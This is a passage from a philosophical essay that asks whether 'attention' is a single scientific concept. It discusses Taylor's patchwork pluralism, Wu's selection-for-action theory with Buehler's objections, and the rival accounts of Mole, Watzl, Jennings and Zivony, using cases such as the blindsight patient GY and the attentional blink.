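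This shows that the inference is bad but, as Taylor acknowledges, not that selection is absent from the concept. To show that selection is absent, he relies on how the researchers define their terms and on the test's design, which lets them vary the location cues and the conflicting arrows independently. The test's design is weak evidence, because an experimenter can independently vary how hard it is to find an object and how hard it is to choose a response even if both are kinds of selection.

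Resolving a conflict between two answers also looks a lot like selecting one of them. Taylor objects that people who read Posner's definition this way assume that all attention involves selection, which is the point in dispute. That is a fair reply to a philosopher defending a theory, but it is less effective against Oberauer, who found that control consists of selection in the computational models he reviewed.

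Alerting is a better example for Taylor, because a sentry can be alert before there is anything to select. A monist could call alertness a disposition to select, but someone can have a disposition without exercising it, just as a glass can be fragile for years without breaking. Kentridge's concept applies to something GY does with information about a disc, and Posner's concept of alerting applies to a state someone can be in while nothing happens. Even if executive attention turns out to be a form of selection, selection and alerting are still two concepts.

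### Would a general concept be useful?

Different concepts can still fall under a broader one, as "triangle" and "circle" fall under "shape". Taylor gives two arguments against a general concept of attention of this kind.

One argument for pluralism is parsimony. Pluralists and monists both accept the narrower concepts of attention, but monists add another. Taylor finds this addition peculiar because the extra concept is supposed to be central to how psychologists think, yet they never state it and several deny that it exists. Taylor sees no reason to believe in it, since the needs of each area of research already explain why the narrower concepts developed.

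A monist can reply that people often follow rules they can't state. English speakers say "a big red bus", not "a red big bus", though few could explain why. Linguists have good reason to believe in a rule about adjective order because it predicts which new phrases will sound right. The parsimony argument therefore depends on whether a general concept of attention would explain or predict anything.

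Taylor also argues that a general concept of attention would not be useful, because the narrower concepts are useful for being specific. "Executive attention" identifies an ability by its role in resolving conflict, which distinguishes it from alertness. A concept that covered both would have to leave out whatever distinguishes them, so it could not replace either one. Researchers who wanted to make a claim about all the narrower kinds could list them.

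He compares this with biologists' various concepts of species. The phrase "a group of organisms" could cover them all, but it is too vague to help biologists.

The example of shapes shows that this argument goes too far. If you double every length in a flat figure, its area becomes four times as large, whether the figure is a triangle, a circle or the outline of Norway on a map. A list of claims about triangles and circles could not replace this general claim, which also covers shapes that nobody has named. The word "shape" is therefore useful for stating general claims, even though it can't replace a more specific word like "triangle".

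"Shape" is useful because we can say informative things about all shapes, whereas we can say very little about all groups of organisms. Monists therefore need a generalisation about attention that covers the party guest, the sentry and the Stroop volunteer, and that we could expect to hold in unstudied cases. Taylor adds that it must apply only to attention. For example, all three abilities may be defined by what they do, but working memory is too. One attempt to answer him, the 2021 philosophy thesis *Attention as a Scientific Cognitive Concept*, defends Wu's idea of selection for action as a general concept made up of narrower ones, each based on a way of measuring attention.

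Monists could also say that their theory is about what people do, while psychologists study the mechanisms that allow them to do it. Taylor doubts that the two fields divide so neatly. Psychologists study self-control, which is something people do, and Mole thinks a football team can attend, although a team is not a person. Even if the division worked, "attention" would have one meaning in philosophy and several in psychology, which Taylor calls "pluralism one level up".

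### Hardness in metals and rubber

In 2023 Taylor developed a more detailed account, in which attention is a patchwork concept. The meaning of such a concept shifts in orderly ways between scientific contexts, and this produces several subconcepts. The philosophers Mark Wilson and Philipp Haueis had already used this idea to explain the concept of hardness.

An engineer can test the hardness of a metal by pressing something into it with a known force and measuring the dent that remains. The shallower the dent, the harder the metal. This doesn't work for rubber, which springs back and would seem harder than steel. Engineers test rubber with a durometer, which measures how far a point sinks in while the force is still being applied. For ceramics, they may measure how quickly sand wears the surface away.

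Different hardness instruments measure different properties. Those used on metals mainly measure yield strength, the stress at which the material starts to deform permanently, and those used on rubber measure elastic stiffness. A scientist would be mistaken to ask which of these properties is real hardness.

Engineers seem comfortable using "hardness" in several senses. Missouri S&T's *Introduction to Hardness Testing* calls the term ambiguous when used alone. Teaching material from Kiel University describes hardness as a combination of elastic, plastic and fracture properties, with no single formula relating it to them. In soft metals, though, one common hardness number is about three times the yield stress in kilograms per square millimetre. An engineer can therefore use a dent to estimate the strength of a soft metal, but can't apply the same formula to rubber. The ambiguity causes no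 problems as long as everyone knows which material and test the term refers to.

### Three subconcepts of attention

According to Taylor, subconcepts can differ in four ways: their scale, the technique researchers use to measure or manipulate the thing, the properties that qualify something as an instance, and the things that qualify. He describes three subconcepts of attention in these terms.

| | Cueing in adults | Gaze in infants | Activity in visual cortex |
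|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | The whole person | The whole person | Visual areas V1 and V2 |
| Technique | Give a cue and time the response | Show several objects and track the eyes | Scan the brain |
| What counts as attending to something | Responding faster to it after a valid cue than after an invalid one | Looking at it and not at other things | Showing the activity previously linked to attending to its location |
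| Applies to | Adults and targets | Infants and the objects they look at | Adults and parts of a display |

Researchers measure attention in different ways because they have different questions and face different practical constraints. Babies can't follow an instruction to look at the centre and press a button when a star appears. So in a 2009 study, Teodora Gliga and colleagues showed six-month-olds a ring of pictures containing a face among things such as alarm clocks and birds, and recorded which picture the babies looked at and for how long. Other researchers have measured changes in babies' heart rates or recorded which objects bees fly towards.

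In a 2009 study, Ritobrato Datta and Edgar DeYoe wanted to detect attention without relying on behaviour. People lay in a scanner and kept their eyes on the centre of a display like a dartboard. The researchers first told them which segment to attend to, and recorded the activity in visual cortex for each one. Then the participants chose a segment themselves and didn't reveal it until the researchers had analysed the scans. The researchers identified the right segment every time.

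Taylor counts a concept as a patchwork if two of its subconcepts differ in any one of the four ways. That seems too easy to satisfy. A nurse can take a patient's temperature with a mercury or an infrared thermometer, and "temperature" means the same thing either way. To show that "attention" has several meanings, one has to find differences in what counts as attending.

These differences can lead to conflicting conclusions about what someone is attending to. Suppose Nadia is in a scanner with her eyes on a mark at the centre of the screen, and an arrow points left. Activity in V1 and V2 changes just as it did earlier when she attended to the left. But over many trials, she responds to targets that appear there no faster than she does after a misleading arrow. She is attending to the left by the standard of the scans, but not by the cueing standard. By the standard for babies, she is attending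 to the mark because she is looking at it.

Similarly, when Zénon and Krauzlis silenced part of the superior colliculus in monkeys, the animals performed worse although visual cortex still showed its usual sign of attention. In people, Meyyappan, Rajan and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Visual Spatial Attention Control*, found that covert attention raised activity in higher visual areas before a target appeared. They left open whether such changes improve performance.

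On the patchwork account, no one standard is the correct one, so there may be nothing more to discover about whether Nadia is "really" attending. But the standards could also be imperfect ways of detecting the same thing. When two thermometers disagree, we usually suspect that one is wrong rather than conclude that there are two kinds of temperature. A researcher can sensibly say that a baby was staring at a face without attending to it, which would be a contradiction if attending to something just meant looking at it.

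Datta and DeYoe's result is also hard to describe if their scans define attention. They checked their predictions against what the participants said they had done. Their success is impressive only if the predictions could have been wrong about where people were attending.

Taylor's comparison with hardness would be convincing if the tests of attention measured different properties, as the hardness tests for steel and rubber do. To find out whether they do, researchers need to know what happens in the brain when the tests disagree, not just how experimenters define their measures.

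### Did GY attend to the disc?

Taylor uses the patchwork account to explain a dispute about GY. The philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that GY attended to the disc, because GY could not report it. For Prinz, attention is the process that makes information available to working memory, the short-term store people use when they report something, reason about it or act deliberately.

As Taylor points out, this definition prevents experiments like Kentridge's from finding attention without awareness. The experimenters have to show that the person was unaware of something, normally by asking them. But if the person can't report it, Prinz will say that the information was not available to working memory, so the person was not attending to it.

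Prinz instead attributes GY's faster responses to what he calls orienting. In orienting, neurons narrow the areas they respond to around the cued place, so more of them respond to whatever appears there. Taylor replies that Kentridge could accept this account and call the process attention, since it gives the disc an advantage. The problem is even clearer in Posner's terminology, where "orienting" is one kind of attention.

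The two definitions serve different purposes. Prinz wants to explain what makes a perception conscious, so he needs a concept that separates conscious from unconscious perception. Kentridge wants to find out whether attention and awareness can occur separately, so he needs a test for attention that does not depend on awareness.

To see whether they really disagree, Taylor restates their claims without the word "attention", adapting a method from the philosopher David Chalmers. In this version, Kentridge claims that GY prioritized information from part of the scene without being conscious of the disc. Prinz claims that information about the disc was not available to GY's working memory, and that GY was not conscious of it. Both claims can be true, and if Kentridge and Prinz accept both, their disagreement about whether GY "attended" is only about what the word means.

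Prinz could still argue that he has the better definition. He claims that all ordinary cases of attention share one process, in which information becomes available to working memory, and that the simplest explanation is that attention just is this process. Taylor doubts that the process matches ordinary usage so exactly, and sees no reason why psychologists should have to follow that usage.

Discovering a natural kind can also settle a dispute about a word. A prospector who defined gold as any shiny yellow mineral would have been wrong about fool's gold, because gold turned out to be an element with its own chemistry. If attention were a natural kind, Kentridge or Prinz might have mistaken something else for it. The evidence from neuroscience does not yet show that attention is a natural kind, so for now that evidence does not favor either of them.

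Other parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether GY was completely unaware of the disc. Foley and Kentridge explain in *Type-2 Blindsight* that most people with blindsight are sometimes aware of something in their blind area, depending, for example, on how much an object contrasts with its background. One patient described a feeling "as if a finger is pointing through the screen". People may also deny awareness when they are merely unsure. Earlier work suggested that this caution could not fully explain the gap between performance and reported awareness for stationary objects, though it might for moving ones.

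When the experimenters asked GY whether he had any feeling that something was there, he said no. But in the 2025 article *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, all eight patients with blindness caused by brain damage reported some vision or other sensation in their blind areas at least occasionally, and four reported it on more than 10% of trials. If GY had some faint awareness that he didn't report, he is not an example of attention without awareness, even by Kentridge's definition.

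That would leave the evidence from people with normal vision, which is mixed. Kentridge and colleagues describe an experiment by Ryota Kanai and colleagues, who hid images shown to one eye by showing a rapidly changing pattern to the other. Attention to a feature affected how people processed the unseen images, but attention to a place did not. In 2026, *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* reported three experiments in which a cue shown to one eye briefly sped up responses to targets shown to the same eye. In an initial test, participants could not tell which eye was receiving the image. The researchers did not repeat that test at the end, so some participants may have learned to tell.

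Another factual question is whether availability to working memory explains consciousness, as Prinz believes. He could state his theory without the word "attention", and deciding how to describe GY would not show whether the theory is true. To test it, researchers would need a way to detect consciousness that did not rely entirely on what people can report, because Prinz also uses the ability to report something as the main sign that it has reached working memory.

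### A job for the general concept

Taylor has not always defended the word "attention". In his doctoral thesis, he recommended dropping it from debates about what attention is, what it does and how it relates to other abilities. He still thought that attention existed and that the word could stay where it caused no trouble. He compared it with "sport", which is fine in a history of rugby but unhelpful in an argument about whether chess is a sport. In the 2018 paper, he set eliminativism aside as an "extreme position" but added that there was nothing inherently wrong with ending up there. By 2023, after writing about conceptual fragmentation with Vickers, he was arguing against eliminativism.

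These positions are partly compatible. A psychologist could avoid the word when arguing about GY and use it when planning an experiment. But in the earlier work Taylor thought that the narrower concepts were sufficient for theory. If so, an eliminativist can keep them and drop "attention". To answer the eliminativist, Taylor needed to find a use that only the general concept has.

Taylor answers that the general concept guides scientists when they design new tests. They start with a general strategy, which is to give someone a range of information to select from and find a way to measure what they select. Next they consider what they want to find out and what limits them, such as babies' inability to follow instructions. Then they choose a suitable technique and decide what will count as attending, which creates a new subconcept. Taylor argues that without the general concept, scientists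 would lose the strategy they start with.

But a psychologist who had never used the word "attention" could follow the strategy with only the concept of selection. Taylor agrees with Wu that selection is not enough for attention, since a machine that sorts gum balls by size selects them without attending to them. If the general concept of attention helps researchers rule out cases like this, it must contain more than the strategy does, and Taylor does not say what else it contains.

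The word "attention" may help researchers avoid bad tests. Suppose a bee flies to a blue flower instead of a yellow one. It has selected the blue flower, but it may have noticed both equally and preferred blue. A researcher interested in attention would want to rule that out. But the word becomes easier to replace as we explain more precisely what it adds. Here, the researcher could ask instead whether the bee gives priority to information about one flower.

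The 2023 account also conflicts with Taylor's 2018 argument. In 2018 he denied that selection had to be part of what the tests measure, on the grounds that every psychological task involves selection. In 2023 he says that selection is a necessary part of the experiments that test for attention. If this only means that people have to select something, it is equally true of memory experiments and gives no guidance specific to attention. If it means that researchers measure what people have selected, it does not fit the test of alerting, which measures how much a warning speeds people up. All three subconcepts in the 2023 account are about selecting something, and the account does not include the sentry, Taylor's best example in 2018.

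Taylor could reply that he never claimed to have found the only use of the general concept, and that he distinguishes how scientists test for attention from what attention is. He therefore doesn't have to say that all attention is selection. But this reply doesn't explain where the test for alerting came from or why psychologists call it a test of attention.

I think it's better to defend the word more modestly, as a useful but not indispensable way to find related research. Someone who wants to test attention in bees can use it to look up how other researchers tested attention in babies, monkeys and patients, including which mistakes they made, even if the tests measure different things. Other labels could eventually serve this purpose, but psychologists would have to agree on them first.

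### Family resemblance

Taylor had earlier favoured the looser view that "attention" is a family-resemblance term, which John Duncan also proposed in 2006. The standard example of such a term, from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is "game". Chess and football have winners, and football and a child's game of catch involve a ball, but no single feature has to be common to all games. Similarly, the party guest and the Stroop volunteer both have to deal with competing information, the volunteer and the sentry both have to keep their minds on a dull task, and the guest and the sentry are both listening for something.

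This makes it easy to include alerting. In 2015 Taylor counted that as an advantage over the unifying theories he was criticising. Supporters of those theories would have to say that psychologists are wrong to call alerting a kind of attention. The disadvantage is that almost any two mental abilities resemble each other in some way. The sentry's alertness also resembles anxiety, and the volunteer's effort resembles doing arithmetic. Family resemblance does not explain why psychologists call only some of these attention.

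The patchwork account is more informative about the cases it covers. It explains why researchers time button presses in adults but track eye movements in babies, and it can help them predict what they will have to change when they test a new species. Duncan's view doesn't explain these differences, but it allows that the sentry is paying attention without requiring every test of attention to measure a selection.

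## Is there one function or form common to every case of attention?

Family resemblance allows the sentry to count as paying attention, but only by giving up the search for something that all cases share. Monists think such a common feature can be found. Wayne Wu defends the most detailed monist theory, which holds that attending to something means selecting it in order to act on it. The psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann independently proposed versions of this idea in 1987, though Allport doubts that it covers all attention.

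### Selecting something to act on

Selection alone is not enough for attention. A machine that sorts gum balls, an example from Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action* (2011), selects without attending, and so does a single neuron that responds to one stimulus and not another.

To find what is missing, Wu considers a problem that anyone who acts has to solve. Suppose you can see a football and a basketball, and could kick either one with either foot. You can make only one of these four possible kicks at a time, so you have to settle on one ball and one foot. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because there are many things to respond to and many possible responses. In his view, selecting the football to guide your kick is attending to the football.

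We would need to select even if our mental capacity weren't limited, because someone who could plan all four kicks at once still couldn't perform them all at once. Mental actions also require selection. To recall the capital of Germany, you need to draw on a fact about Germany and not one about France.

Wu's strong claim is that a person attends to something if and only if they select it for action. This combines two claims:

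- Selecting something for action is enough for attending to it.
- Nobody attends to anything without selecting it for action.

A monist who identifies attention with selection for action must show that such selection is both sufficient and necessary for attention. It could be sufficient even if it were only one of several kinds of attention, just as being a poodle is enough for being a dog although most dogs are not poodles. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu argues only for sufficiency, which he considers a less controversial starting point. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish what all cases of attention have in common.

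The gumball machine also responds to what it selects, by sending each ball down a chute. But it doesn't attend, because it isn't a psychological subject. Wu requires that a subject do the selecting, and that the subject's own perceptions, memories or other mental states guide the response.

This requirement is harder to apply inside a person. To pick up a glass, you need precise information about its width where your fingers will close, but you intend only to pick up the glass. Perhaps part of your brain selects the width without your involvement. Wu replies that something other than your perception of the glass would then guide your grasp, whereas reaching for a visible glass is a standard example of a person acting on what they see. He concludes that the brain system's selection either amounts to yours or is enough for it. A critic could say that you choose the glass while a subsystem works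 out the details, much as a driver turns the wheel while the power steering supplies the force.

Aaron Henry raises another objection in *Attention as Selection for Action: A Challenge*, asking whether the selecting is itself an action or a reflex. If it is an action, it seems to need an earlier act of attention to guide it, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent has no role to play. Henry thinks Wu's account can be developed in a way that avoids this dilemma. In the blog post *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu describes attention as part of an action. On this view, when you kick a ball, your attending is the part of the kick in which the sight of the ball guides your foot, not a separate step before it.

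### What experimenters assume

Wu's main argument for the first claim draws on how psychologists design experiments. He thinks they rely on an empirical sufficient condition: if a subject selects something to guide performance of an experimental task, the subject is attending to it. The table applies this condition to five common tasks.

| Task | What the participant selects | How | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
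| Dichotic listening | One of two streams of speech, one in each ear | Hearing | Repeats the words aloud |
| Spatial cueing | The cued place, then the target | Sight | Reports the target |
| Visual search | Items to compare with the target | Sight | Reports the target |
| Memory span | The items in a sequence | Memory | Reports them later |
| Retro-cueing | One item from a display that has vanished | Memory | Reports whether it has changed |

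In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wu expresses what the tasks share as "S m-attends to T to respond R". S is the subject, m is the mode of attention (such as sight or memory), T is the target and R is the response. In dichotic listening, for example, a volunteer uses hearing to attend to the voice in the right ear in order to repeat its words.

These tasks test attention only if participants select what the experimenter intends. A listening experiment, for example, doesn't test what it was meant to if the volunteer follows the wrong voice. The same reasoning lets researchers test animals with very different brains. They attribute attention to bees, which have no neocortex, because bees can respond selectively to a place.

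Wu thinks that neuroscientists depend on the condition too. In an earlier blog post, *What is Attention?*, he writes that a neuron's faster firing does not by itself show that it has to do with attention. Researchers connect the two because the neuron fires faster when the animal selects a stimulus for a task. Wu makes this point against the theory that attention is amplification. He expects many different mechanisms to do the selecting, so he treats attention as something to explain rather than as an explanatory mechanism.

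In *Seeing Circles* (2022), the philosopher Denis Buehler rejects the inference from these experiments. Buehler points out that researchers only need tasks that clearly involve attention, and don't have to believe that every selection for a task is attention. Similarly, a psychologist can study fear by showing snakes to people who are afraid of them, without believing that everyone who reacts to a snake is afraid. Buehler also objects when Wu extends the condition to everyday actions such as kicking a ball, because these, unlike experimental tasks, aren't designed to involve attention.

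### Cueing a place and cueing a memory

Retro-cueing, in which a cue marks where a vanished object had been, is an important test of Wu's claim to unify the field. Psychologists usually say that retro-cueing tests internal attention and spatial cueing tests external attention.

At the Vision Sciences Society symposium in 2024, Wu argued that the two tasks involve the same kind of attention. In both, a cue leads a person to select something in order to respond to it. Wu's article *We know what attention is!*, published the same year, defends the broader view that selecting a target for a task is enough for attending to it.

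*Selection in working memory is resource-demanding* reports that the similarity between the tasks has led other researchers to a stronger conclusion, that one mechanism selects both sights and memories. Wu's theory doesn't require a shared mechanism, because it is about what the selection is for. It is therefore compatible with the modest overlap that Panichello and Buschman found between the two kinds of selection in monkeys' prefrontal neurons.

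Even if the tasks all study one kind of attention, that kind is a very general one. Wu's encyclopedia entry distinguishes visual attention from attention based on memory, and the two are one kind only in the way that a bus and a bicycle are both vehicles. Taylor would ask what the general concept adds. Wu's answer is that experimenters can use it to see how the tasks are related and what a new task must include.

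### A sentry with nothing to select

The five tasks all give people something to select, but a sentry on a quiet night may have nothing to select. The closest case in Wu's encyclopedia entry is someone who watches for a target in a particular place. They select the place to be ready to respond, as people do in spatial cueing before the target appears.

This account works for a sentry watching a gate, but not for one who is wide awake and ready for trouble from any direction. It also doesn't explain the effect of a warning tone that tells people something is about to happen but not where. Wu could say that the second sentry selects the whole surroundings, but then it is unclear what that sentry leaves out.

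Alternatively, Wu could say that this kind of alertness is not attention and only prepares people to attend. That is a reasonable way to use the word "attention". But his argument relies on the tasks that attention researchers use, which include tests of alerting, so he would need to explain why he trusts the researchers about spatial cueing and not about alerting.

Alertness is a serious problem for the strong claim, and for anyone who wants selection for action to cover both the sentry and the party guest. It doesn't refute the empirical sufficient condition, which applies only to people who select something.

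### Noises and flashing lights

Attention captured by a sudden event is also a problem for the strong claim. Suppose you are watching traffic at night when an advertisement lights up. You attend to it for a moment without moving your eyes, then go back to the traffic. You seem to have attended to the advertisement without doing anything about it.

Buehler uses this example in *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* (2018). He adds that captured attention often works against what a person is doing. Attention shifts within about 100 to 120 milliseconds, and people usually can't stop the shift even when they know it will interfere with their task.

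In *What is Attention?*, Wu replies that "action" includes mental actions and simple, unintended behaviour. For example, people typically turn towards a loud bang or wonder what it was. A commenter on the post described a patient who is paralysed for surgery but still conscious. The patient can't move, yet attends to the pain. Wu suggested that the patient's involuntary thoughts about the pain could be the response.

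In the 2011 paper, Wu argues that attention requires some response. Wu imagines a creature that is aware of three objects but has no capacity for attention. When a fourth appears, it is simply aware of four. Making every new object look brighter would not give the creature attention, just as pressing on your eyeball to blur one object doesn't make you attend to it. Wu thinks the change has to affect what the creature does. A critic could reply that an attended object must be available to guide action but need not guide it every time. Wu considers availability too weak a requirement, because all four objects might be available at once.

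Buehler argues that Wu faces a dilemma. If "action" has anything like its ordinary meaning, the theory leaves out the advertisement, but if any mental response counts as action, the theory includes far too much. When you walk, for example, the way the scene seems to flow past you helps you keep your balance. Your perception of this flow guides a response, but you don't usually attend to the flow.

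Wu has suggested several more specific responses, but Buehler finds problems with each. You might attend to the advertisement without thinking about it, and you might forget it at once, so attention can't require either thinking about it or storing it in memory. Experiments like those on GY suggest that people can also attend to things without becoming conscious of them, so the response can't be conscious awareness either. Buehler's dilemma is a good reason to doubt the strong claim, at least until someone specifies which responses count.

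### Acting out of habit

Habits are a problem even for the weaker claim, because people seem to select things for action without attending to them. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl describes coming home and switching on the light in a familiar room. You select the switch as the target of your movement, but your attention may be elsewhere. Cat Saint-Croix, another philosopher, gives the example of climbing stairs. You almost never notice yourself adjusting each step to the distance between the stairs, even though a small irregularity can trip you.

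Wu replies that people attend automatically in such cases and don't notice. He compares this to eye movements. People shift their gaze one to three times a second and are unaware of most of these shifts. If people overlook so many shifts of visual attention, their impression that they weren't attending to the switch is weak evidence that they weren't.

Skilled perception gives Wu some support. When untrained people search an X-ray, they tend to look at conspicuous features with no medical importance, while an expert radiologist's eyes go to the abnormality. The radiologist intends to search the image but does not plan each eye movement. Few people would deny that this is attention, so a selection can be automatic and still be attention.

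The radiologist is trying to find something in the image, whereas the person switching on the light may be thinking about dinner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laura Bickel has defended Wu by arguing that selection history can direct attention during a habitual action, without a conscious intention or a conspicuous object. Her argument makes it more plausible that habits involve attention, but it doesn't establish that every habitual movement does.

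To explain what would show that attention is absent, Wu uses a textbook definition of attention as selecting targets for further processing. This definition counts your selection of the light switch as attention. Taken literally, though, it also counts what the light-sensitive cells in your eyes do, since they select wavelengths for the brain to process further. Wu rightly denies in his encyclopedia entry that this is attention. He can exclude the cells by requiring that a subject do the selecting, but then the textbook definition no longer settles his dispute with his critics over whether you attended to the switch.

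### The circles in the attentional blink

Buehler thinks psychologists already accept that selection can occur without attention, even in their own experiments. His main evidence is an experiment on the attentional blink, a brief failure to notice something that appears soon after something else.

In a typical version, people watch a rapid stream of digits, about ten a second, with two letters hidden among them. They usually report the first letter correctly but often miss the second if it appears between about 200 and 600 milliseconds after the first. They miss it much less often if they can ignore the first letter. According to most explanations, the first letter keeps people from attending properly to the second.

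Sung Jun Joo and colleagues tried this in 2009 with a different second target. People looked for a digit in a stream of capital letters, then judged which of two groups of circles, one on each side of the screen, had the larger average size. A new display appeared every 71 milliseconds. The circles appeared one, three, four, seven or ten displays after the digit, and three of those gaps fall within the usual attentional blink.

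The blink did not occur. People judged the circles correctly 69.0% of the time when they also had to report the digit, and 68.9% of the time when they did not. Guessing would have given 50%. The gap between the targets made no difference. Joo and colleagues concluded that information about average size remains available "even in the absence of focused attention".

Buehler takes this as an apparent counterexample to Wu's empirical sufficient condition. People selected the average size of the circles to guide their answers, even though the digit should have kept them from attending to the circles. Buehler says that even if the experiment is flawed, it shows that psychologists consider selection without attention possible, so they can't be committed to Wu's condition.

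Buehler supports the claim that the blink prevents attention with recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. When someone selects an object on one side of a display, electrodes over the back of the head on the opposite side usually record a signal called the N2pc. In 2006 Roberto Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that this signal disappeared during the blink when people had to report both targets. Buehler suggests that such signals could eventually replace behaviour as the test for attention, but acknowledges that nobody has recorded them during the task with the circles.

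### Distributed attention

Wu objects that Buehler overlooks the word "focused". Researchers who study how people judge averages commonly distinguish focused attention, which people direct at individual objects, from distributed attention, which they direct at a whole set. Joo and colleagues themselves say that people judge average size best in a "distributed attention mode". On this reading, the attentional blink affects focused attention but not distributed attention.

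Wu also denies that the N2pc could be a general test for attention. To measure it, researchers compare the two sides of the head, which requires a target on one side of the display. In the standard blink task, everything appears in the centre, so there can be no N2pc. If its absence showed a lack of attention, people would not be attending even to the first letter, and the blink could not be a loss of attention. Recording the signal during the circle task might not help much either, since people have to compare groups on both sides.

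Buehler had considered whether another kind of attention selects the circles. He argues that Wu can't just suggest one and must show that it is a serious candidate. For example, some evidence suggests that people can direct attention to features such as colour during the blink, but this doesn't seem to be enough to select the target. Distributed attention is a better candidate than the ones Buehler discusses, because the experimenters say that people use it for this task.

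However, according to Wu, studies of this sort define distributed attention by what people select, so someone who picks out the average size of a set in order to report it is using distributed attention. If that is all the term means, the participants attended to the circles by definition, and no experiment in which people report an average could show otherwise.

Wu responds similarly to other proposed counterexamples. He says that habitual actions may involve automatic attention, and so may implicit learning, in which people pick up patterns without trying to. Implicit learning seems to need little or none of the mental capacity used for deliberate tasks, but Wu says that automatic attention might be less affected when that capacity runs low. Psychologists often conclude that people can do something without attention because a second task doesn't interfere with it. If attention can be immune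 to interference, they lose one of their main ways of showing that it is absent.

Whether this makes the theory unfalsifiable depends on how Wu intends the condition. If he means it as a definition, experiments can neither refute nor confirm it, and he can recommend it only because it is useful.

Psychologists' writing gives mixed evidence for the condition as a claim about what they assume. Joo and colleagues describe people as using distributed attention, but they also describe judgements of average size as immune to "depleted attentional resources". In the second description, attention is a supply that can run low without affecting the judgement, which is closer to Buehler's view.

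The claim that people attended to the circles can be tested if distributed attention does more than let them report averages. Joo and colleagues remark that people judge averages best when their attention is distributed, so researchers could make people concentrate on a tiny area just before the circles appear and see whether their judgements get worse. If the judgements do get worse, distributed attention helps explain the result. If nothing people do with their attention affects their judgements, it would be hard to see why anyone should say they attended to the circles. So Wu's reply to the circles experiment is reasonable, but the general strategy of finding another kind of attention needs independent tests for each kind.

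### Attention as a way of doing something

Wu looks for a function that all cases of attention share. Another kind of monist thinks they share a manner of doing things. In 1886, F. H. Bradley asked whether there was a special activity of attention and answered, "There is no primary act of attention, there is no specific act of attention." He thought any activity of body or mind could be active attention if an interest prompted it and the person became engrossed in the result. He later changed his mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a modern theory back to his 1886 view.

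Haste is a simpler example of the same idea. People can eat, write or pack a suitcase hastily. These activities use different muscles and skills, and nobody looks for a haste process common to all of them. Yet haste is a single thing, because it always consists of doing something faster than is usual or sensible.

Christopher Mole's cognitive unison theory compares attention to an orchestra playing in unison. The unison consists in how the musicians play together, and no single musician produces it. Mole thinks that people do a task attentively when the mental processes relevant to it work together on that task and on nothing else. These processes differ between tasks, so no single process is attention. If Mole is right, monists should expect neuroscientists' failure to find one mechanism for all attention.

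This theory deals better with the sentry than Wu's does. A sentry's task is to keep watch, and the sentry does it attentively if no daydream or other business competes with it, even when nothing is in sight. The party guest also fits well, since the guest's hearing, memory and understanding of language all work on one conversation. The Stroop volunteer is only partly attentive, because the volunteer keeps reading the words as well as naming the colours. Captured attention is harder for the theory to explain. When a bang interrupts someone writing a letter, they attend to the bang, but they had no task that involved listening to it. Mole would have to say that they briefly take up a new task.

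On the simplest version of the theory, full attention is rare because people's minds are usually also doing something irrelevant. Mole accepts this and treats most everyday attention as partial. The philosopher Yair Levy objected in 2019 that the theory can't explain activities such as listening and observing. Someone half-listening to the radio while cooking dinner must be paying it some attention, but their mind is far from working in unison on the programme.

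Mole replied to Levy in 2024. One possible defence is that attention comes in degrees, depending on how close a person is to unison, so the cook attends to the radio a little. But a defender would still have to say how close is close enough for listening, and why a divided mind counts as partly attending to two things instead of fully attending to neither. Philipp Koralus keeps the basic idea but compares an attentive person to someone answering a question. Because someone can answer one part of a question but not another, Koralus thinks this comparison gives a better account of divided attention.

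### Priority, control and modulation

Watzl argues that what cases of attention share is the order they give to a person's mental life. At any moment, some things on a person's mind have priority over others. The guest gives one voice priority over the rest, and the volunteer tries to give the colour priority over the word. Together, such relations between items form what Watzl calls a priority structure. Attention is the process that gives the mind this structure, whether or not the priorities serve an action. The sentry fits if watching has priority over daydreaming. Watzl also argues that every conscious creature has such a structure and therefore attends. This account may be too broad, because even James's dazed and scatterbrained person is conscious. Watzl would have to count that person as attending in some way, although James described the state as the opposite of attention.

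Carolyn Dicey Jennings thinks that attention is mental selection under the control of the subject. In *The Attending Mind*, Jennings begins with a reader who finds it hard to concentrate on a philosophy book in a noisy world, and connects attention to the question of whether we control our own minds. The reader, the guest and the volunteer all try to control what their minds select. The theory excludes the gumball machine, which has no subject to control the selection. Taken strictly, it may also exclude cases where a bang captures someone's attention, since the person doesn't control that selection. The sentry controls whether to stay on watch, but it is less clear that the sentry selects anything.

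At the 2024 symposium, Zivony proposed that attention unfolds alongside perception. On this view, every case of attention would share a continuing influence on what people perceive. Many models assume instead that the brain processes a sight without attention up to some moment and with attention afterwards. Zivony's theory suits the attentional blink, where researchers find that the first target disrupts later stages of processing to different degrees. The theory is easiest to apply to sights and sounds. To cover the Stroop volunteer, Zivony would have to extend it from perceiving the word to choosing an answer. The sentry may have no perception yet for attention to influence.

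### Which cases have to fit?

These theories disagree about what attention is and which cases they have to explain. The table shows how they seem to apply to the three hardest cases.

| Theory | A sentry alert to nothing in particular | A flash that briefly captures attention | A light switch found by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu (strong claim) | Probably not attention | Attention, if a slight mental response counts as action | Attention |
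| Mole | Attention, if nothing else occupies the mind | Attention only if noticing the flash is a task | Not attention, if the mind is elsewhere |
| Watzl | Attention, if watching has priority | Attention | Not attention |
| Jennings | Unclear | Perhaps not attention | Probably not attention |
| Zivony | Unclear | Attention | Unclear |

*Attention as a Unitary Concept* found that selection covers only about half of the current meanings of "attention". A theory that defines attention as a kind of selection could still be right about that half, but it would not unite everything people call attention. Monists can reply that some uses of the word are mistaken, just as it is a mistake to call fool's gold "gold".

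However, monists can't all give this reply about whichever cases trouble their theories. Wu could leave out the alert sentry and keep the habitual movement, while Mole could do the reverse. Each theory would then fit all its remaining cases, but the two sets of cases would differ. To decide between the theories, monists need a reason, independent of their own theory, for including or excluding a case. It would help to know whether findings about listening to one voice also hold for staying alert or finding a light switch.

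## Can attention be a natural kind without a single mechanism?

Findings about one case of attention might hold for others even if no single mechanism produces every case. Attention could then still be a natural kind on some theories. Theories of natural kinds differ over whether the members of a kind must share an essence, a cause or only a function.

### What the theories require

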